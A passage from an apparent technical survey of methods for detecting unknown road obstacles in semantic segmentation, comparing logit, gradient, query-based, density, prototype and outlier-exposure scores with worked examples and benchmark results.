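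The full method took 75 milliseconds per Cityscapes-sized image on a 2020 graphics card, against 61 for the segmentation network alone. It also recovered most of the lost segmentation accuracy. At the threshold that catches 95% of unknown pixels, its mean intersection over union on Cityscapes was 68.65%, compared with 26.19% for the raw maximum logit.

Smoothing can erase small obstacles, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The central pixel has only about 16% of the weight in their filter. If a raised score covers 6 by 6 pixels, only the central sample falls inside it, so an obstacle whose score was 3.5 above the road's ends up only about 0.6 above it. An object 5 cm high is about 6 pixels tall in the image at 20 metres.

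Standardizing can also hide an obstacle. If the network labels the tyre as fence instead of road, with the same logit of 5, the standardized score is 0 and the tyre no longer stands out, although the raw maximum logit still separates it from the road around it. This may explain why *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* reports a lower AP for the standardized score (39.65) than for the raw maximum logit (53.06) on the Lost and Found test images, where only the road counts. Nearly all normal pixels there are road, so standardizing has few differences between classes to correct. The networks may also have differed, because the standardized score was computed with its original code.

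The means and standard deviations also come from the training streets, so the score is less reliable elsewhere. He and colleagues list an AP of only 3.4 for it on the obstacle track, which has unfamiliar road surfaces.

### Gradient norms

During training, the gradient of the loss shows how strongly an example would change the network's weights. A trained network should have small gradients on familiar data and larger ones on unfamiliar data. Maag and Riedlinger turn this into a score for each pixel, called PGN. There is no correct label at test time, so they substitute an artificial one that gives every class the same share, 1/K, and consider only the weights of the last layer. Their formula then splits into two factors:

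$$s = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\lVert p \rVert_{0.5}\,\lVert \psi \rVert_{0.5}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_{0.5} = \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{|v_j|}\Big)^2$$

Here p is the vector of softmax probabilities and ψ is the feature vector that enters the last layer. The network has already computed both, so the score adds only about 1% to the running time.

The first factor is another measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It equals 1 when one class has all the probability and K when all classes are equal. In the example it is 1.05 on both the road and the tyre, and 2.04 at the kerb, so only the second factor can separate the tyre from the road. For two feature vectors of the same Euclidean length, the second factor is larger when many features are weakly active than when a few are strongly active.

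The standard derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1/K, but Maag and Riedlinger use p_k(K − 1)/K. When all classes are equally likely, the standard derivative is zero, while the first factor in their score is at its largest. PGN is therefore easier to justify as a combination of softmax uncertainty and feature size than as a true gradient.

PGN works well on familiar streets. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, it reached an AP of 69.3 and an FPR95 of 9.8%, compared with 52.0 and 30.0% for entropy. Its AP was also higher than entropy's on the anomaly track (42.8 against 31.6), but lower on the obstacle track (16.5 against 20.6), where both scores are too low to be useful.

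### Scores from a network that proposes regions

Mask2Former works differently from the networks above. It holds a set of learned vectors called queries, usually 100. For each image, every query i produces a mask and a set of class probabilities. The mask value m_i, between 0 and 1, gives the degree to which a pixel belongs to the query's region. The probability p_i(k) gives the chance that this region shows class k, and one extra class, "void", stands for no known class. The score of class k at a pixel adds up the contributions of all the queries:

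$$q_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\, m_i$$

These class scores replace the logits, and they don't have to add up to one over the known classes. A pixel that no mask covers has a low score for every known class, so the network can in effect classify it as none of them.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that individual queries specialise in single classes. To test how independent they were, they removed all queries except the specialist for one class and measured how well the network still segmented that class. For most classes the result hardly changed, and it dropped only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. They therefore treat the network as a collection of separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. If a pixel can belong to only one class, the probability that it is unknown is one minus the sum of the class probabilities. Dropping the constant gives the score, whose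 name stands for "rejected by all":

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \tanh(q_k)$$

Tanh maps the positive class scores to values between 0 and 1. The next table compares RbA with the negative maximum class score on four invented pixels.

| Pixel | Class scores | −Maximum | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | (0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | −0.97 | −0.77 |
| Kerb | (0.48, 0.47, 0.01) | −0.48 | −0.89 |
| Tyre | (0.10, 0.03, 0.02) | −0.10 | −0.15 |
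| Unknown object with mixed labels | (0.30, 0.30, 0.30) | −0.30 | −0.87 |

The kerb gets two moderate votes. The maximum counts only one of them, so the kerb looks half unknown, while RbA adds both and ranks the kerb as more normal than the road. This removes the border problem without any smoothing. However, as the last row shows, RbA also scores an unknown object as normal if it collects weak votes from several classes. This could happen with something like the sloth that Maag and Riedlinger's network labelled partly vegetation, partly terrain and partly person. Nayal and colleagues grouped pixels by their class scores and found that unknown ones typically received almost no votes, which suggests that such cases are less common with this type of network.

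On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, RbA reached an AP of 60.96 and an FPR95 of 10.63% without training on pasted objects, compared with 58.52 and 22.14% for the maximum class score on Mask2Former. RbA's summing rule thus adds little to AP but roughly halves the false positive rate at 95% recall, as one would expect if it mainly removes false alarms at borders.

Most of the improvement over the older scores comes from the network. Nayal and colleagues extracted image features with Swin-B, a large transformer. When they replaced it with ResNet-101, the smaller convolutional network that Jung and colleagues had used, RbA's AP fell to 30.1 and its FPR95 rose to 26.3%. Standardized logits did better, with an AP of 36.55 and an FPR95 of 14.53%, although the rest of the network also differed. Nayal and colleagues also cut the decoder that refines the queries from nine layers to one,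 because extra layers improved the segmentation of known classes but made unknown objects harder to detect. A carmaker therefore can't simply add the score to any Mask2Former it already has. According to Shoeb and colleagues, Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B with about 200 million parameters, is impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Hand-picked queries, a road polygon and CLIP

Maskomaly, a method from 2023, uses an already trained Mask2Former without changing it. As Yan and Elger describe it, the method combines two maps. The rejection map starts at 1 everywhere and drops wherever a query confidently recognises a known class. The acceptance map starts at 0 and rises wherever one of four particular queries is active. With c_i as the highest class probability of query i, the two maps and their combination are

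$$S_r = \min_{i \in \text{confident}} (1 - m_i c_i), \qquad S_a = \max_{i \in A} m_i c_i, \qquad S = 0.6\, S_r + 0.4\, S_a$$

A query counts as confident if its best class is not void and has a probability above 0.7. The set A contains queries 31, 32, 49 and 83, which the method's developers found to respond to anomalous structures. These numbers are specific to one trained network. After retraining, query 49 may respond to something else, so someone has to look for suitable queries again, using images that contain unknown objects.

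The rejection map also uses the strongest single query instead of a sum, so it has the border problem that RbA avoids. If one query supplies each class score in the last table and the four special queries stay inactive, the road scores 0.02, the kerb 0.31 and the tyre 0.54. Maskomaly adds smoothing at the borders to reduce the border problem.

Yan and Elger reproduced Maskomaly and found that its performance depended strongly on the images. It reached an AP of 94.13 on the ten validation images of the anomaly track, where the objects are mostly large, but only 17.20 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where the obstacles are small.

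Their 2026 extension adds the search for gaps in the road that the first section introduced. They find the gaps by thresholding the mask of query 20, which responds to the road, at 0.5. CLIP then compares an image patch around each gap with 19 short descriptions, one for each Cityscapes class, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If the best match has a confidence above 0.8, the gap's score becomes 0.05. Otherwise it becomes 0.99, and this value overwrites the Maskomaly score.

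The step raised AP on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 17.20 to 67.41 and cut FPR95 from 35.72% to 11.20%. Adding general descriptions of unknown things, such as "an unexpected object on the road", raised AP to 75.01 and left FPR95 unchanged. This AP, reached without any training, is higher than RbA's on the same 100 images. On the anomaly track's ten images, where the objects are easy to find, AP fell slightly to 92.83.

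The fixed values make the method sensitive to mistakes by CLIP. If the road query leaves out a manhole cover and CLIP does not match it to a known class with enough confidence, the cover gets 0.99, near the top of the scale. A real obstacle gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two. The road query is also hand-picked, like the four queries in Maskomaly.

### A separate yes-or-no output for each class

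A network can also learn independent classes from the start. *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* replaces softmax with a sigmoid function for each class, which turns each logit into its own probability between 0 and 1. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so all of them can be low at once. The network must be trained with the sigmoids, since applying one to the tyre's logit of 5 in the first example would still give road a probability of 99.3%. Unlike the softmax loss, the sigmoid loss fixes the level of the logits, because a logit of 0 always means a probability of one half.

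The probability that a pixel belongs to none of the K classes, if the classes are independent, is

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - p_k)$$

Borders between classes also raise the score, so a kerb pixel with probabilities of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement scores 0.25. The paper gives border pixels extra weight in the training loss so that the network's predictions there favour one class more clearly. Rare classes raise the score too, because the network often gives similar probabilities to a rare class and a common one that resembles it. Merging the 19 classes into seven broad groups raised the AP of the final method on the Fishyscapes validation images from 25.88 to 32.43.

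The product alone cannot tell an unknown object from an unfamiliar patch of road. To separate them, the network learns one more output, called objectness. All pixels of cars, people, traffic signs and other foreground classes carry the label "object" in addition to their own class, while road and other background pixels do not. The unknown objectness score multiplies the two:

$$S = p_{\text{object}} \prod_{k=1}^{K} (1 - p_k)$$

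Suppose a tyre and a patch of odd asphalt both have class probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. Subtracting each probability from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.72 for both. If the tyre has an objectness of 0.8 and the asphalt 0.05, multiplying by objectness gives final scores of 0.58 and 0.04. The asphalt no longer triggers an alarm, although the network is just as unsure about its class.

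On the full Lost and Found test set, scored only on road pixels, objectness raised AP from 33.96 to 81.50 and cut FPR95 from 29.49% to 3.92%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for NoKnown, because the full set includes the images with children and bicycles that NoKnown leaves out. On a 2017 data-centre graphics card, the method took about 16 milliseconds per image, while two methods that reconstruct the image took 125 and 191 milliseconds.

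On the Fishyscapes validation images, where the whole scene is evaluated, objectness cut FPR95 from 43.92% to 27.92%, but AP fell from 32.19 to 25.88. The paper attributes the fall to obstacles that received low objectness. The network learned what an object is from examples such as cars, people and signs. A crate has a clear outline and will probably receive high objectness, but a flat plank or a heap of spilled gravel may not. Multiplying by low objectness pulls the anomaly score towards zero, even when the network is unsure about every known class.

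## Density and distance scores computed from the network's features

The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of a pixel's features. A feature vector unlike any in the training images can therefore still point in the direction of the road weights, and the farther out it lies in that direction, the higher its road logit. Density and distance scores avoid this problem by skipping the last layer and comparing a pixel's feature vector directly with those of the training images. They give a high anomaly score to a vector with few training vectors near it.

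An invented network with two classes, road and pavement, and two features per pixel shows the difference. Its road logit is twice the first feature, and its pavement logit is twice the second. In the training images, the features of road pixels average (3, 1), with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The features of pavement pixels average (1, 3), with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.

| Pixel | Features | Logits (road, pavement) | Highest softmax probability | Entropy in bits | Squared distance to the nearest class |
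|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical road | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | 98.2% | 0.13 | 0 |
| Kerb | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | 50% | 1.0 | 5 |
| Cobbled road | (6, 1) | (12, 2) | 99.995% | 0.0007 | 9 |
| Tyre | (9, 1) | (18, 2) | 99.99999% | below 0.0001 | 36 |

The maximum softmax probability, entropy, the maximum logit and energy all rank the tyre as the most normal of the four pixels. Only the distance in the last column ranks it as the most anomalous.

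### Distance to the class means

The last column holds the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector z lies from a class mean in units of that class's own spread:

$$d_c^2(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (z-\mu_c), \qquad s = \min_c d_c^2(z)$$

Here μ is the mean feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of that class, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Both come from a single pass over the training images, without retraining the network. The kerb lies one unit from the road mean in each feature, which is one standard deviation in the first feature and two in the second, so its squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5. If road features follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of road pixels at distance d or more from the mean is e^(−d²/2). This share is 8% for the kerb's distance, 1% for the cobbles' and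 about one in 66 million for the tyre's.

Real feature vectors are much longer, which makes the tyre harder to find. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) used the 256 features that DeepLabv3+, a common segmentation network, computes just before its logits. With 256 independent bell-shaped features, the squared distance of a normal pixel averages 256 and has a standard deviation of about 23. The tyre is six standard deviations off in one feature, which adds only 36 and is hard to tell from normal variation. An object that is just one standard deviation off in every feature adds 256 and stands out.

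The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class's features form one bell-shaped cloud. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes the objection that this may not be true. In tests that scored whole images, using small photographs from 100 classes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) reports an area under the ROC curve of 66.0 for the Mahalanobis distance and 75.4 for the maximum softmax probability, where 50 is chance.

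### Learning the density with a normalizing flow

Blum and colleagues replaced the bell-shaped cloud with a density that a network learns. Their method, which benchmark tables list as embedding density, uses a normalizing flow. This is an invertible network g that maps each feature vector z to a new vector η of the same length. Training adjusts g until the new vectors of normal pixels follow a standard bell curve. The density of the original features is then

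$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(\eta;\, 0, I) + \log \left| \det \frac{dg}{dz} \right|, \qquad \eta = g(z)$$

The determinant measures how much g stretches the space around z. The flow stretches space strongly where the training features were tightly packed, so the density is higher there. Each layer of the flow leaves part of the vector unchanged and uses that part to compute how to scale and shift the rest. The layer's determinant is then the product of the scaling factors, which is quick to compute. The anomaly score is −log p(z).

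The flow needs neither class labels nor unknown objects, and its weights take up far less memory than the training features. Blum and colleagues trained separate flows on several layers of the segmentation network. They subtracted the average score of each layer's training features from that layer's scores, so that layers of different sizes became comparable. For a single Gaussian, this gives (d² − D)/2, where d is the Mahalanobis distance and D is the number of feature dimensions, so the method generalises that distance. They preferred to take the lowest score across the layers, so a pixel counts as unknown only if its features are unlikely in every layer. They chose this rule to avoid flagging normal pixels that have few training examples.

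The flow did much better on pasted objects than on real ones. In the first published results of the benchmark, *Fishyscapes* (2019), the lowest-score version reached an AP of 62.1 on the synthetic Static images but only 4.3 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. On the March 2019 edition of the Web images, it reached 78.9. For the June edition, the benchmark's makers added motion blur, depth blur and glow to the pasted objects, and its AP fell to 41.9. The new objects were probably not harder to detect, because the AP of plain softmax barely changed (17.7 to 17.8) and that of Monte Carlo dropout rose slightly (52.1 to 54.7). The flow's March score therefore probably came partly from detecting signs of the pasting.

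### Several clusters per class

A car's wheels, windscreen and painted metal look very different. If one feature is near 0 on wheels and near 10 on windscreens, a single Gaussian for the class would have its mean at 5, so a value that no car pixel has would count as the most typical of cars. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by giving each class several means.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *GMMSeg*, built the mixtures into the segmentation network itself, in place of the usual softmax layer:

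$$p(z \mid c) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{cm}\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{cm}, \Sigma_{cm})$$

Each class c has M Gaussians with weights π. Expectation-maximization fits them by alternating between computing the probability that each training feature belongs to each Gaussian and using these probabilities to update the means, covariances and weights. Meanwhile, the ordinary segmentation loss trains the layers that produce the features, and expectation-maximization updates the Gaussians as the features change.

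Bayes' rule turns the densities into class labels, and the negative of the highest class density is the anomaly score, so one network provides both outputs without pasted objects or a second round of training. Liang and colleagues report that mean intersection over union on Cityscapes was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than with softmax versions of the same networks. They also report better anomaly detection on Fishyscapes Lost & Found than all the purpose-built methods they compared, which started from softmax networks.

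Mukhoti and colleagues use a simpler version in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*. After training, they fit one Gaussian per class and sum the densities, weighting each class by its frequency. They found that a class's mean features hardly depend on pixel position, so a single mean and covariance per class are enough. Their method took 264 milliseconds per image, about the same as the plain network, while dropout with five passes took 1,577 milliseconds.

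### Nearest neighbours

Distance to the nearest training features requires no assumption about the shape of a class. The usual version scales every feature vector to length one and takes the distance to the k-th closest training vector:

$$s = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert_2}$$

Scaling discards the length of the vector. In the invented network, the directions of the tyre at (9, 1) and the cobbles at (6, 1) are only three degrees apart, so the tyre would get a low score if the training images included cobbles.

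Computing a nearest-neighbour score for a segmentation network requires a search at every position in its feature map. Blum and colleagues counted more than 10,000 searches per layer for one image, so they could use only one layer. Their nearest-neighbour score had an AP of 3.5 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, about as low as the flow's.

Galesso, Argus and Brox obtained much better results in *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) by combining the nearest-neighbour distance with the network's energy score. The combined score, cDNP, beat each score alone on every benchmark and with all four feature extractors they compared. The gain was largest in FPR95. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, cDNP reached an AP of 88.9 without training on pasted objects.

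### PixOOD

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) also combines a class output with a distance, but it learns from the training data how to weigh the two.

1. DINOv2, the image model trained without labels, divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and gives each patch a vector of 1,024 features. Its weights stay frozen.
2. A small network, trained on Cityscapes, turns each patch's features into one logit per known class.
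3. For each class, a clustering step condenses the training patches into at most 1,000 representative vectors, called prototypes. The clustering uses only patches in which more than 90% of the pixels have the same label.
4. Each patch then gets a pair of numbers for every class c, z_c = (logit of c, distance to the nearest prototype of c).
5. A two-dimensional Gaussian describes the pairs of normal training patches of class c. A second Gaussian, very wide and centred on zero, stands for unknown objects, which could land anywhere. The likelihood ratio r divides the first density by the second.
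6. A lookup table F_c gives the share of normal training patches of class c whose ratio is no higher than r.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, write the final score as

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_c F_c\big(r(z_c(x))\big)$$

A patch with a score of 0.95 fits its best-matching class worse than 95% of that class's normal training patches do. The scale is the same for every class, so a designer can choose the threshold based on the false alarm rate acceptable for the car.

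Step 5 relies on Neyman and Pearson's result that, of all rules that wrongly reject at most a given share of normal patches, a threshold on the likelihood ratio misses the fewest unknown patches. This holds only if both densities are correct, and the density for unknown objects is a guess. Reducing the 1,024 features to two numbers makes the guess easier to justify and the normal density easier to estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) replaces the guess with a ratio learned from stand-in unknown objects.

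Suppose there are two classes, road and truck. Normal road patches have a road logit of 10 ± 2 and a distance to the nearest road prototype of 5 ± 1. Normal truck patches have a truck logit of 8 ± 2 and a distance to the nearest truck prototype of 7 ± 1. If the Gaussians fit exactly and the density for unknown objects is nearly flat, F is e^(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance of the pair (logit, prototype distance).

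| Patch | Road pair | F for road | Truck pair | F for truck | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary road | (11, 4.5) | 0.78 | (−4, 15) | 0 | 0.22 |
| Cobbles | (8, 7) | 0.08 | (−2, 14) | 0 | 0.92 |
| Crate | (6, 9) | 0.00005 | (2, 12) | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Loose tyre | (5, 9) | 0.00001 | (6, 8) | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The crate fits neither class and gets the highest score. The loose tyre resembles the wheels in the truck class, so it scores lower than harmless cobbles. If only the road class counted, the tyre would score above 0.9999. The formula would also give a score of 0.99 to a patch with an average logit and an unusually small distance of 2 from a road prototype, because a Gaussian falls off on both sides of its mean.

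Tests by Vojíř and colleagues agree with the tyre example. They averaged the AP over three sets of road images, counting only road pixels. The AP was 72.9 with all 19 classes in the formula and 94.8 with only road and pavement. Using road alone lowered it to 90.8, because false alarms then appear where road and pavement meet. When they scored whole images, the two-class version failed because it treats every building as unknown. For whole images they propose a unified version, which takes the highest logit and the shortest distance over all classes and needs only one Gaussian for normal patches.

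The prototypes save a great deal of memory. Vojíř and colleagues shrink a Cityscapes image to 1792 by 896 pixels, which gives 8,192 patches, so 2,500 training images produce about 20 million. Storing them all would take some 84 gigabytes, compared with 78 megabytes for 19,000 prototypes. To find the prototypes, the clustering minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ki}\left(\frac{d(x_i, c_k)}{\beta_k} + \log \beta_k\right)$$

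where d(x_i, c_k) is the distance from patch i to prototype k. The weight w_ki first spreads each patch over several prototypes and then gradually concentrates on the nearest. The scale β_k lets a prototype cover a larger area where patches are sparse. Unlike ordinary k-means clustering, the formula does not square the distance, so a few odd patches have less influence. Prototypes that attract too few patches move to a random new position.

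Replacing a single mean per class with 200 prototypes raised AP from 88.1 to 94.1, while going from 200 to 1,000 added only 0.7. The clustering method mattered little, since a softened k-means with 200 prototypes reached 93.0. Interpolating the feature map to seven times its resolution helps because a distant obstacle can be smaller than one patch, and it raised AP from 92.1 to 94.8.

### Feature collapse

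All these scores fail under feature collapse, where the network gives an unknown object the same features as a known class. If the tyre in the first example had the features (3, 1), its distance to the road class would be zero. Ordinary training encourages feature collapse because it favours features that separate the known classes and does nothing to preserve other details. For example, a network can tell road from the other 18 classes without recording whether a dark, rough surface is flat or curved.

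The usual remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For two inputs x and x′, the feature extractor h should satisfy

$$a\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; b\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

with a greater than zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, because different inputs can't get the same features. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) pursues both with residual connections and spectral normalization. A residual block adds its input to its output, h(x) = x + g(x). Spectral normalization limits how far g can stretch a difference between inputs by dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor. If g stretches differences by at most a factor L below 1, the block shrinks them to no less than 1 − L of their size.

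With L = 0.5, the guaranteed minimum distance after ten blocks is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the original. The guarantee therefore prevents different inputs from having identical features, but an unknown object can still end up very close to the road. It also applies to differences in pixel values, which are large between two photographs of the same asphalt in sun and shade.

A related remedy, used by DUQ and SNGP, is to replace the network's last layer with a distance-aware one, whose confidence falls as features move away from the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that both methods require extensive changes to the network and its training, and add settings to tune. Their segmentation experiments used a network with residual connections, but they do not list spectral normalization among the training settings, so the results give little evidence about whether combining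 the two works on street scenes.

The self-supervised backbone DINOv2 learned its features from a large image collection without class labels, so its training did not push it to discard information that doesn't help separate the 19 street classes. PixOOD keeps the backbone frozen, so training on Cityscapes cannot cause a collapse later. However, DINOv2's training images may well include tyres, crates and deer, which are unknown only in the sense that they are missing from the class list. Good results with DINOv2 therefore do not show how a density score would handle objects absent from the backbone's training images.

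### Low density as a sign of novelty

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that softmax entropy captures ambiguity, while feature density captures novelty. In their example, the network mislabelled a large patch of an image. Density was low across the whole patch, but entropy was high only along its edges. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, density separated correct from incorrect predictions better than entropy, dropout or a three-network ensemble at most thresholds. But the experiment measured errors on ordinary test images for the known classes and did not include a set of unknown objects.

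Rare but normal pixels can also have low density, especially when classes are weighted by frequency. Suppose road makes up 30% of the training pixels and motorcycles 0.1%. If the two classes have the same spread and do not overlap, a typical motorcycle pixel has a density 300 times lower than a typical road pixel. This is the same density as a road pixel 3.4 standard deviations from the road mean. GMMSeg avoids this problem by weighting all classes equally, and PixOOD by comparing each patch only with normal patches of the same class.

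Neither can help with rare appearances within a class. PixOOD flagged mountains and the see-through roof of a convertible, which do not occur in Cityscapes. Vojíř and colleagues explain that the method models the training images and does not generalise from them to the concept of a car. They add that an alarm for anything that looks new may be useful in some applications. On a road, though, such alarms would often be false, as they were when dropout uncertainty was high on unfamiliar asphalt.

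Ambiguous pixels can have low density too. The kerb in the first example lies between two classes, at a squared distance of 5 from both. The version of PixOOD with one model per class makes consistent errors along class borders, perhaps partly because step 3 excludes patches with mixed labels.

An unknown object can get a higher density than normal pixels. With 256 independent Gaussian features, the density is highest at the mean, but almost no normal pixel lies there, since the typical squared distance from the mean is 256. A bland object whose features are all average would be unlike anything in the training data, yet its squared distance would be zero and its log density would be 128 higher than that of a typical normal pixel, so it would be scored as extremely normal. A flow can make the same mistake, because it also computes density from a Gaussian.

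The most direct evidence comes from tests of both types of score on the same backbone. Vojíř and colleagues measured an AP of 73.9 for the maximum softmax probability, 81.1 for the distance to the nearest prototype and 94.8 for PixOOD, which combines logit and distance. Distance was the better single score, which supports the case for density. But adding the class logit improved AP by almost 14 points, so distance alone does not measure novelty perfectly. The cDNP results support the same conclusion.

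### Results on Lost and Found

The next table compares scores on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where only road pixels are evaluated. The first three rows come from Shoeb and colleagues, and the rest come from Vojíř and colleagues.

| Score | AP | FPR95 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 30.14 | 33.20% | 10.32 |
| Maximum logit on DINOv2 | 60.19 | 12.88% | 41.32 |
| Embedding density | 61.70 | 10.36% | 27.55 |
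| PixOOD, all classes separately | 51.77 | 20.09% | 25.37 |
| PixOOD, unified | 64.16 | 9.41% | 23.04 |
| PixOOD, road and pavement only | 85.07 | 4.46% | 44.41 |

Embedding density does far better here than on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, although both sets come from the same recordings. This is probably mainly because Fishyscapes also scores pixels on house fronts, trees and parked cars. On the unfamiliar surfaces of the obstacle track, embedding density fails almost completely.

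PixOOD's AP of 85.07 is the highest among the detectors that Shoeb and colleagues list for this set. Vojíř and colleagues also include NFlowJS in their comparison, which reached 89.28 by training on artificial unknowns generated by a flow. PixOOD's AP depends on restricting the score to road and pavement. With all classes, it is close to or below that of a plain maximum logit on DINOv2, although the two networks may differ in backbone size and in the layers on top. PixOOD's mean F1 of 44.41 is slightly below the 45.4 of the gradient score PGN, which has a much lower AP. Vojíř and colleagues attribute most of PixOOD's errors to scoring each patch on its own, which leaves holes in large objects and scattered false alarms in cluttered scenes.

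A smaller network may be enough. De Martino and colleagues replaced the large DINOv2 model with its small version and reached an AP of 87.46 and an FPR95 of 1.81% on 1,203 Lost and Found frames. The small model is fast enough to run on a car's computer at lower resolution, but its AP falls sharply when the whole frame is evaluated. They consider their result consistent with the published one for the large model, although theirs is for the full test set rather than NoKnown. The newer DINOv3 reached an AP of only 78.86, probably because it uses larger patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

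### How useful a single pass is

Researchers have doubted whether scores from a single pass can replace dropout and ensembles. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) identified only one earlier single-pass method that worked for semantic segmentation. Postels and colleagues compared several single-pass methods and, according to *Quantifying Model Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation using Operators in the RKHS* (2022), found them less reliable than Bayesian methods, such as dropout, when images differ from the training data and in segmentation.

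The results on road obstacles are mixed. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, dropout reached an AP of 9.8 and the best flow reached 4.7, both too low to be usable. On NoKnown, the flow reached 61.70, well above dropout's 36.78, and needed only one pass through the segmentation network.

A car also needs a threshold that gives a similar false-alarm rate on new roads, and the doubts about changed images matter most for this requirement. PixOOD's threshold of 0.95 is set to give 5% false alarms per class on the calibration images, which are also the training images. On an unfamiliar road surface, far more than 5% of the normal patches may exceed it.

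Recent work has also tried to avoid modeling the training streets. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever region a user marks with points. The method places three points on the lower part of the image, where the road should be, and two near the top to exclude buildings and sky. A pixel's anomaly score is one minus SAM 2's confidence that it belongs to the road. A second model then estimates depth, and the method discards flagged regions that lie level with the surrounding road, such as manhole covers. A density score cannot make this check because it contains no information about height above the road.

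## Training the score on stand-in unknown objects

A density score is fitted to normal streets, so it needs an assumption about what everything else looks like. PixOOD, for example, uses a very wide Gaussian. Developers can replace this assumption with examples by training the network to give high anomaly scores to pixels of objects outside its class list, a method called outlier exposure. These objects stand in for the unknown ones a car may meet. They usually come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, or from ADE20K, a similar collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

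A typical procedure, close to the one that Nayal and colleagues used for RbA, has four steps:

1. Train the segmentation network on Cityscapes in the usual way.
2. Pick COCO photographs that show none of the Cityscapes classes. If people or cars remained, the network would learn to treat them as unknown.
3. Cut out an object along its outline, paste it into a Cityscapes scene and mark its pixels as unknown.
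4. Continue training briefly, with the usual loss on normal pixels and an additional loss that rewards a high score on the marked ones.

Methods differ mainly in the loss they add. For RbA, 300 COCO images and 2,000 training steps were enough, with objects pasted into about a tenth of the training images. Training changed only the last layers, which hold 0.21% of the network's weights.

### Entropy maximization

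Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, mixed whole COCO photographs into the training instead of cutting out objects. For a normal pixel x with label y and a COCO pixel x′, their loss is

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

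The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K, which is also when entropy is highest. With three classes, the term is 3.08 for a COCO pixel with probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.10 for one with equal probabilities. Plain entropy works only if the network happens to spread its probabilities across classes on a strange object, whereas this loss trains it to do so.

In their later chapter on unknown objects, Chan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for choosing entropy. The expected surprise of a labelled image combines the entropy of the labels given the image with the rarity of the image itself. Measuring rarity requires estimating a density in a very high-dimensional space, but the network already provides the entropy. Training can therefore make the entropy separate known from unknown objects. The argument assumes that street images do not differ much in rarity,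 an assumption they say needs further examination.

On the Lost and Found test images, the training raised the AP of entropy from 46 to 76 and cut FPR95 from 35% to 9%. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) on Cityscapes fell from 90% to 89%. A weaker network's AP rose less, from 36 to 51, and its mIoU fell more, from 80% to 76%.

The training also raises entropy on some normal regions, so Chan and colleagues added a meta-classifier to filter out false components. It describes each flagged component by its average entropy, its size, the ratio of its interior to its border and similar measures. A logistic regression then estimates whether the component touches a real obstacle, and the method discards components that probably don't. The next table shows each combination on Lost and Found at the entropy threshold that gave its best F1 score, among thresholds of at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to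 1. Lower thresholds damage the segmentation too much.

| Network | Filter | Threshold | False components | Missed obstacles | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Trained on COCO | No | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Original | Yes | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Trained on COCO | Yes | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The filter alone removes more errors than the training alone. It discards most false components, so the threshold can be set low enough to catch more obstacles. However, it was trained on labelled components from the same test set, leaving out only the component being judged. Lost and Found consists of video frames, so the filter was probably trained on the same obstacle in neighbouring frames and may do less well on a new road.

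### PEBAL and DenseHybrid

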